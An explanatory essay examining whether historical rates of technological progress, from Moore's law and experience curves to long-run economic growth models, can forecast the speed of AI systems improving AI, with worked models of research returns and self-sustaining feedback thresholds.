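# Whether past rates of technological progress carry over to AI self-improvement

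## The inference from past technologies, and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help even more with making the next ones. Some of this already happens at AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But nobody has watched such a process run for long, so forecasts of its speed have to rely on technologies with a longer record, mostly computer chips.

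For decades the density of components on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. People use this history to defend three different predictions about how fast AI would progress if AI systems took over the work of improving it. Some expect a similar pace, because this sort of technology has improved by steady doubling before. Others expect much faster progress, because the researchers would now get better with every doubling, which human chip engineers never did. Still others expect a slowdown, because chip makers kept up their pace only by putting ever more people on the job.

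### Rate, return and effort

Three separate quantities might carry over from chips to AI. The yearly rate is how much the technology improves in a year. The return to research is the number of times the technology's level doubles for each doubling of research effort, which includes human researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing power for experiments. The third quantity is how much that effort grows each year.

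When progress is steady, the yearly rate is the return multiplied by the growth rate of effort. With a return of two and an effort that doubles every four years, the technology doubles every two years. The familiar charts show only the resulting progress, not the return or the growth of effort behind it. Two technologies could both improve by 40 per cent a year for four decades, one with a constant staff of 100 researchers and the other with a staff that grows from 100 to 1,800. Their charts would look identical, but if all hiring were about to stop, a forecaster who knew this would expect the first technology to keep improving at the same rate and the second to slow.

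Chips resemble the technology with the growing staff. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They split growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, and report that across industries, products and firms, the number of researchers rises substantially while their productivity drops sharply.

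Falling research productivity does not imply a low return to research. Suppose a technology doubles ten times at a steady pace while research effort doubles five times. By the end, the same yearly improvement takes 32 times as much effort, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 32. The return to research is two throughout, because the technology doubles twice for each doubling of effort. The return is the figure needed to predict what a much larger research force, which automation could supply, would achieve.

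Feedback in technological progress is not new. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. On their account, AI may differ in how much of the work the technology does. As AI systems take on a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up a growing share of the whole pipeline. Research effort in the chip industry grew largely because firms and governments paid for more people. In AI, it could also grow because the last round of research succeeded. Anyone who applies the chip industry's yearly rate of progress to AI is also assuming the pace at which that industry added researchers.

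### Good's argument

The classic case for expecting something faster comes from the statistician I. J. Good. An early version appears in Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he predicts an "explosion" once people have a good enough machine and put it to work designing a better one. The version that later authors quote is in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that many of them date to 1965. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

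1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

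Good left step 4 unsaid, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research organisation Forethought, states it. The argument has a larger gap after step 4, because knowing that each machine can design a better one does not tell us how much better or how soon. To conclude that a series of improvements leads to an explosion, Good has to assume that a better designer produces a proportionately better successor, or at least produces it faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the assumption about quality the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

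In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long this continues, each machine is more intelligent than the one that made it, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers.

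Chalmers's conclusion still follows if the proportion holds for only a limited number of generations, say a hundred, as long as those generations add up to something far beyond human level. This is a fair reply to the worry that no such proportion could hold all the way to infinity, and it makes the assumption much easier to believe. The assumption then becomes a factual question about how much improvement a better designer produces over the range that matters, and the record of other technologies is one of the few places to look for an answer.

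The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Partly for this reason, much of the recent modelling uses the efficiency of AI systems, which has natural units, instead of intelligence.

### Three terms for self-improvement

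Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that authors use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not yet reached that point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes even cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun even if they agree on the facts. The broad sense, in which AI contributes to better AI, is more useful for comparisons with earlier technologies because it leaves open how much of the work the AI does and what results.

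Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. For example, an AI company might stop hiring and stop buying hardware. If its models still improve faster each year than the year before, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the speed-up disappears, it depended on new staff and hardware. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last even if AI systems did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that some authors have nevertheless treated full automation as sufficient.

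An intelligence explosion is a very large and fast rise in AI capability driven by self-improvement. Chan and colleagues have in mind years' worth of advances arriving within months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define the term strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This strict version describes a curve in a model, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to follow such a curve to the end. Modellers use it because it may fit well for a period before some limit takes over. A rise driven only by better algorithms and data, with the stock of chips held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. Much current work concentrates on this possibility because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas factories need time to produce better hardware.

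### The inputs to AI research

Discussing return and effort in AI requires a few terms for what goes into a model. Training compute is the computing power used to train it. For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days supply a million chip-days. Experimental compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, such as by training several small models with and without a new method. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. So even a very clever automated researcher might spend much of its time waiting for chips to test its ideas on.

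Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability requires, so it doubles when the requirement halves. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, or about one every nine months. This is a narrow test, and they say that a fuller account would also look at what models can do with their training and how the gains vary with model size.

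Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers make half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the researchers to make twice the discoveries. Economists like the measure because it lets them combine effects that follow from one another, such as how much more efficient algorithms raise AI capability and how much more capable AI speeds up research. Good's missing assumption is, in effect, that the combined effect of these steps is large enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

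### Slowing, steady or accelerating

A thought experiment shows how much depends on the difficulty of each further step. In it, AI systems do all the work of designing faster chips, and they run on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes two years. Each later doubling requires the same amount of work, but the designers are twice as fast as before, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Chalmers traces the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Chalmers stresses that this "speed explosion" is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion.

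This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, and the doublings keep arriving every two years. If each takes three times as much, the intervals lengthen from two years to three, then to four and a half. If the work grows by only half each time, the intervals shrink from two years to eighteen months, then to about thirteen and a half months, so progress speeds up even though research gets harder at every step.

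Which course to expect depends on how fast research gets harder compared with how fast the research force grows, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to settle the question. If AI labour is the only input and expands in step with the technology, the dividing line is a return to research of one. In practice, Moore's law has required growing capital as well as labour, each new generation of chips takes time to produce, and physics will set a limit somewhere.

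When progress slows, the technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady exponential growth means the same percentage every year, which can look like acceleration because the absolute steps get bigger, from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity doubling every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is very fast by ordinary standards but still too slow for what most authors mean by an explosion. Accelerating growth means that the yearly percentage rises, though the quantity need not reach infinity by any particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a system that improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after, a pattern that could continue for ever without reaching infinity.

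### Three views of the record

There are roughly three views of the precedents. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the first, that technological change has been accelerating for a very long time and that self-improving AI will continue the trend. Others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think automated research would break with past rates, because human minds of a roughly constant kind produced those rates. Yudkowsky therefore treats the intelligence explosion as a question about the growth that follows when a system reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. Sceptics such as Thorstad read the history of chips, drugs and farming as a record of diminishing returns, and want strong evidence before they believe that AI will be the exception.

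## The view that the long record of acceleration will continue

People who expect past rates to continue can cite a record that predates the silicon chip. Computing was getting cheaper for half a century before anyone built an integrated circuit, and world economic growth had been accelerating, with interruptions, for thousands of years before that.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The line curved upwards on a chart where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, he wrote, it was doubling every year.

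Five technologies produced this curve in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then barely at all as it nears its limits, when a new technology takes over. He therefore predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 but expected computing to keep improving, probably through three-dimensional circuits. A critic who points out that chips will hit a physical limit would also have to argue that no new technology will replace them, and by Kurzweil's count such a replacement has already happened four times.

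Kurzweil also needs a reason for the pace itself to rise, and he gives two: better computers help people design better computers, and cheaper computing attracts more money. In his mathematical model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and computing power per dollar is assumed to be proportional to W. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant. Better tools alone therefore produce exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then adds total spending on computation, N, which gives dW/dt = kNW. Knowledge now grows at the rate kN, so its doubling time shrinks as spending rises.

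All the acceleration in this model comes from spending, N, which Kurzweil assumes grows exponentially. If spending levelled off, the same equation would again give a constant doubling time. So even in the best-known argument for accelerating returns, progress accelerates because people put in more and more resources.

### Experience curves and their tests

Computing is only one technology, and an unusually successful one. To find out whether trends persist in general, researchers have tested two simple rules on many technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, the total amount ever produced. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 per cent, the 2,000th unit costs 20 per cent less than the 1,000th,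 and the 4,000th costs 20 per cent less again. A plot of cost against cumulative production is called an experience curve.

Wright's law and Moore's law make the same predictions when cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, but different ones when production changes pace. If a factory triples its output, Wright's law predicts faster progress, while Moore's law, which depends only on time, predicts the same rate as before.

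The usual test is hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available in some past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013. According to their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5 per cent a year, so each extra year added more to the error than the year before.

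*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts nearly always miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. This makes it hard to tell from past data whether time or production predicts progress better. The distinction matters for AI because automation would be the sort of sudden change in activity on which the two laws disagree.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the clearest account of how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, a collection that runs from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift. Every year the cost falls by its usual percentage, give or take a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. In the simplest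 version of their model, the variance of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks piling up. The second comes from having misjudged the trend to begin with, and it becomes the larger one once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

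Farmer and Lafond mostly based each hindcast on five past changes, which let them make 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to twenty years. With so little data, the formula predicts a typical error five times as large at ten years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. It fit the actual errors well, especially after they allowed for shocks that tend to run in the same direction from one year to the next.

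The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39 per cent a year, with yearly shocks of about 0.24 in log cost. A ten-year forecast based on the last five yearly changes would, on average, predict a fall of about 150-fold, with a typical error of a factor of three or four in either direction. A forecast could miss by that much and still correctly predict an enormous improvement.

This is good evidence for extrapolation, but only for technologies already known to be improving. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs were not clearly falling, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Coal, which they discuss separately, costs about the same as it did in 1890 after inflation. AI is already improving, so the results apply to it, but they don't measure how often a promising technology goes on to improve.

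The other reservation is that Kurzweil's argument needs the rate of improvement to rise, while the model supports only its persistence. The model gives each technology its own constant average rate, ranging from one or two per cent a year for aluminium to more than 50 for DNA sequencing. A forecaster who follows it expects AI to keep improving at roughly its present rate and has no reason to expect that rate to rise. However, Farmer and Lafond cite long-run studies of computing that, like Kurzweil, found faster than exponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less.

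### Jumps ahead of trend

A trend can hold for decades and then break in a single year. In *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts looked for such breaks in other technologies, reasoning that their frequency could serve as a baseline for AI, to be adjusted as evidence about AI itself came in. The group measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate.

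Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports results for 37 trends, or 38 by the count in her summary. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and another five produced between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are probably the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per unit weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

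About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps. This overstates the share for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained one, and Grace treats the figure as an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of these might pass the stricter AI Impacts test, which would make 8 per cent. The AI Impacts trends averaged about one large jump per thousand years each over their whole histories. Predicting that a trend will continue through the next year is therefore nearly always right, but the same prediction is less reliable over a century.

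Some of the jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so ships still held the speed record for the crossing. When aircraft range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, the record speed rose about fourfold in one flight. Anyone who had followed aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Similarly, steady gains in AI could have little effect on some outcome until they pass a threshold, and then a large effect all at once.

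Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to discard the old growth rate as well as the old level.

### Hanson's growth modes

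The economist Robin Hanson finds the same pattern of long, steady growth followed by a sudden change of rate in the history of the whole economy. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes three economies that each grew at a fairly constant rate.

| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous economy |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | Not applicable |
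| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold |

Hanson reasons that another change of the same size would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, and the world economy would then double in a week to a month. He adds that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we see.

Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. He seems to have calculated the article's shorter figures from a doubling time of about six years, his estimate for the industrial economy in an earlier working paper.

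In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted two kinds of curve to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. One adds up four exponential curves, and the other combines three, with an extra parameter for how gradually each gives way to the next. They fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but their forecasts differ. The three-part curve, which Hanson prefers, puts the next doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, while the four-part curve allows anything from under three weeks to four years.

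Hanson also ran a hindcast, in which the four-part curve did better than the three-part curve he preferred. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-part curve predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the following century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-part curve predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the transition to industry too late.

Two transitions are very few to generalise from. The evidence for the older one is also thin, since Hanson's foraging growth rate depends on two estimates of prehistoric population, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about 500,000 people over a million years later. He took both from studies of population history. The genetic analysis behind the first estimate did not rule out steady growth between those dates, but it provided no stronger support for it. The claim that growth sped up enormously twice still holds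 despite these problems, but the projected doubling time of weeks is much less secure.

The stronger part of Hanson's argument is his explanation of what could cause a third transition. Most inventions improve one small part of the economy and so have little effect on the whole. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human workers in general would matter far more than a better engine. Factories could make such machines much faster than families can raise and educate children. The cost of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and wider use of computers would make them improve even faster.

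Hanson had in mind software copies of human brains, and his forecast doesn't require machines to be smarter than people or to redesign themselves. He found the kind of intelligence explosion Good described interesting, but thought it unlikely any time soon.

### A world economy that speeds up as it grows

Others read the same history as one smooth acceleration. On this view the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last. Hanson fitted a simple curve of this type to his data and found an average error of 10 per cent, much worse than either of his own fits. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, makes a better case for this view. He starts in 10,000 BCE, because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and lets random shocks such as plagues and wars push the economy off its path.

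Roodman reasons that more people have more ideas. Everyone can use the idea of a plough at once, unlike the plough itself, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. For most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep hardly raised living standards but led to larger populations, which then had more ideas. Roodman credits the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 applied this reasoning to population estimates going back a million years.

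Roodman's toy example shows why the loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation can then add four units of each input. Each input triples from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, output rises another 49-fold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have kept doubling each generation instead of growing faster and faster.

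Most textbook growth models avoid this result because they follow Robert Solow in assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, unaffected by the economy. Roodman finds this assumption implausible, since richer societies spend more on research.

In Roodman's model, fitted to the historical data, world output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread. When he adds natural resources that the economy can use up, output takes off and then collapses. He concludes that growth is unstable over the long run and that another economic explosion is likely if the old patterns continue, most plausibly through AI.

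He also checked the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and seeing how unusual the next figure was. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. So the industrial revolution broke with the earlier trend, as Hanson would expect. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, are all low relative to the model's paths.

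A smaller example shows how such a curve can end. Grace mentions that British warships grew roughly hyperbolically in size during the nineteenth century, and extrapolating the curve gave arbitrarily large ships by the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship that appeared about a decade before that date, seems to have weighed five times as much as any earlier vessel. It lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

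The ancient data are a problem for Roodman too. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so his output series for those millennia is mostly population multiplied by a low and nearly constant income per person. The population figures are also partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used set, joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

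### The recent slowdown and what keeps a curve going

Recent decades have the best data but fit these arguments poorly. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Hanson concedes that output figures for 1950 to 2003 offer little support for recent acceleration. His preferred curve implies that the economy was still speeding up towards a six-year doubling time, but by Roodman's figures the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

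Roodman replies that other slowdowns in history each ended in a burst of innovation. That may be true, but he could say the same about a slowdown of any length.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grow richer. For thousands of years, extra output fed extra people, who produced extra ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families began to have fewer children, more output no longer meant more people, and this feedback loop stopped working. On this account, neither the long acceleration nor the steady growth of income per person in leading countries over the past 150 years is an anomaly, because the same mechanism explains both.

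This is the extrapolators' best reply, because it explains why the acceleration stopped and what could restart it. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, extra output can again produce more minds, this time through spending on chips and electricity. But the forecast then depends on more than the curve. It also requires AI labour to replace human labour in research, and each addition to that labour to produce enough new ideas to fund the next.

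A curve can fit past growth well and still fail to predict future growth. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and predicted, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fit nearly two thousand years of history quite well, but the population growth rate peaked eight years after they published because people began having fewer children.

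Projecting a curve into the future assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Extending Kurzweil's curve assumes that spending on computing will keep growing, and chip makers have also had to keep adding researchers. Extending the curve for the world economy assumes that economic output will keep increasing the number of minds working on new ideas.

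## The view that automated research breaks with past rates

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil about one of his charts, which extended Moore's law to a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, and then along the same line to one a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked why chips would keep improving at the old pace once minds that powerful could work on them. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going.

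Yudkowsky argues that computing speed should double sooner if chip engineers think faster. Engineers improved chips by running experiments, writing design software and learning from each generation how to build the next. In his view, the 18-month doubling time he uses reflects how quickly human engineers did that work.

The engineers behind past progress gained knowledge, tools and colleagues, but their brains stayed roughly the same, and they couldn't use a faster chip to speed up their own thinking. An AI system that does research could run on the chip it had just designed, or use the algorithm it had just improved. On this view, the past yearly rate of progress depended on human researchers, so there is no reason to expect it to continue once AI systems replace them. The return to research (how much progress a given amount of research produces) may well carry over, because it mostly depends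 on how hard the problems are.

Yudkowsky uses an extreme case to test the idea that progress is tied to the calendar. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks physics allows thought at least a million times as fast as ours. At that speed, the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours. It would be odd to expect engineers who think that fast to need another 18 months for their next chip. The example makes a tie to the calendar hard to believe, but it doesn't show how much faster chips would improve, because the million-fold figure covers only thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world, and factories would not run a million times as fast.

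Someone who trusts the trend line can reasonably reply that we can count the transistors on a chip, whereas nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip research, and a forecaster who may invent hidden curves can get any answer. Psychologists have also found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they think through the details. Yudkowsky counters with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical pattern can break down when a new policy changes the behaviour that produced it. Last year's shopping is a good guide to this year's because the same person does it both times. Automating research would change who does the work, so it could break the pattern in the way Lucas described.

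### When each doubling gets harder

Suppose human researchers take 18 months to double the speed of computers, and programs running on those computers then take over the research. The second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes 4.5, and all later doublings finish within 36 months of the start. This is Solomonoff's arithmetic with a shorter first step. Yudkowsky calls his own extrapolation as naive as Kurzweil's, but in the other direction, and concludes from it only that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use their results to make themselves faster.

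The 36-month figure holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. With a return to research of two, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Researchers who are twice as fast finish it in about 71 per cent of the time, so the doublings take 18 months, then 12.7, then 9, and the whole series takes about 61 months. With a return of one, every doubling takes 18 months. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, and so twice as long.

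| Return to research | First three doublings | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added difficulty | 18, 9 and 4.5 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 18, 12.7 and 9 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 18, 18 and 18 months | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 18, 36 and 72 months | About 1,530 years |

All four cases assume that researchers who think twice as fast get twice as much research done. The researchers improve with every doubling in both the first and last cases, but in the last, progress still becomes very slow. So AI researchers would improve and human ones did not, but that alone does not show that progress would speed up.

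When pressed, Kurzweil suggested that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it, which is the case with a return of one. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI systems took over the research. He also argues that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers would have made slower than exponential progress, but their progress was at least exponential.

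That last argument works only if the amount of human research stayed the same, but it grew. With a return of 0.5, human engineers could still have doubled the speed of chips every 18 months if research effort had doubled every nine. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. His colleague Carl Shulman illustrated the gap by remarking that Intel does not employ 343 million people. If spending is a fair measure of effort, the return for chips was above one, which supports Yudkowsky's case far better than the constancy of human brains does.

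*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. In the 36-month example, the researchers would have about a day for the tenth doubling, including designing a new chip, manufacturing it and moving onto it. If each round takes some minimum time, capability can still rise very fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

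### The loop inside an AI laboratory

AI software avoids this manufacturing delay. Cunningham and colleagues model the software loop in three steps:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency. The laboratory can then train a more capable model with the same training compute.
2. The more capable model does more research, or better research, so total research effort rises.
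3. The extra effort produces further improvements in the algorithms, and the loop starts again.

Each step has a strength, and the strengths multiply. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

return to research × effort's elasticity to capability × capability's elasticity to efficiency > 1

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a discovery raises algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent. If capability's elasticity to efficiency is 0.5, capability rises by about 5 per cent. If effort's elasticity to capability is 1.5, research effort rises by about 7.5 per cent. With a return to research of 1.2, the extra effort eventually adds a further 9 per cent to efficiency. The product of the three factors is 0.9, so each round adds less than the one before, and without new staff or chips the yearly percentage gain shrinks. If the return were 1.6 instead, the product would be 1.2, the first 10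 per cent gain would lead to a further 12 per cent, and progress would speed up without new staff or chips.

In the chip example, every doubling of chip speed doubled the researchers' output, so the other two factors multiplied to one and only the return mattered. In a real laboratory the product might not be one, because a 10 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency could produce much more or much less than 10 per cent more research.

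To find the return, a laboratory would compare how fast its algorithms improve with how fast its research effort grows. For example, over one year, research staff might account for 40 per cent of the research budget and double in number, while experimental compute accounts for 50 per cent and doubles twice, and the computing power that runs AI researchers accounts for 10 per cent and doubles six times. Weighted by spending, research effort has doubled twice. If the training compute needed for a given capability has also halved twice, the return is one. Spending works as a weight because a company that budgets sensibly spends more on the inputs that matter more to its research. The calculation also assumes fairly steady progress, which would not hold during an intelligence explosion.

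The elasticity of effort to capability is the hardest of the three to measure. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams either the newest model or the previous one and compare how much research each group completed. Surveys of how much faster engineers work with AI don't measure this elasticity, because they compare AI with no AI, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an indirect method, which multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a figure for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They found almost no public data on that share.

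Researchers also disagree about whether more copies can make up for less ability. Standard models add up AI labour as if they could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Its model therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The objection is a good one, and it can favour either side. If numbers can't replace talent, a million copies of a mediocre researcher achieve less than the standard models imply, but a model with real research talent is worth more.

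A laboratory could estimate the elasticity of capability to efficiency by training similar models with different amounts of computing power and measuring how much their scores rise. This method assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing power used for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider this elasticity the best measured factor, but they cite evidence that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, in which case the assumption would be false. They roughly estimate that the product of all the factors in the condition has been below one so far.

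### Crossing the threshold and moving fast

Yudkowsky illustrates this sort of threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Once each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, the reaction sustained itself and its intensity doubled every two minutes, which left Fermi time to shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew so slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without those late neutrons, its intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and uranium is indeed a poor guide to AI, but the example distinguishes whether a process feeds itself from how long each round takes, which people easily confuse.

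Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold and also distinguishes fast progress from self-sustaining progress. A laboratory below the threshold can progress very quickly if it keeps hiring people and buying chips. A laboratory can also cross the threshold unnoticed, because the first gains are small and take a whole development cycle to improve its research. Rapid benchmark gains are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining. Establishing that would require measuring the parts of the self-improvement loop over several generations of models.

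Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose that at each of two companies, a 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 7 per cent improvement within the company and a 5 per cent improvement at its rival, through published papers, shared tools and departing staff. Each company's own ratio is 0.7, well below the threshold of one. Across both companies, however, every 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 12 per cent, so the improvements compound. A company that measured only its own research could miss that the threshold had been crossed.

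Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a long run of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect what they call growth spurts, because AI will probably help more with some parts of model development than with others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, training still needs half as much as before. Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

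The gains may also remain narrow. An AI system can check within hours whether a change makes training cheaper and learn from the result, but many other skills cannot be tested as quickly. AI could therefore quickly get better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grew at a more ordinary pace, at least for a time. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

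### Slower loops through chips and revenue

The condition so far assumes a fixed stock of chips. But more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps produce still more capable AI. AI systems can also do research on chips. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they add to it. If a 10 per cent gain in capability leads to a further 8 per cent through software and 3 per cent through extra chips, together they are self-sustaining, although neither is alone.

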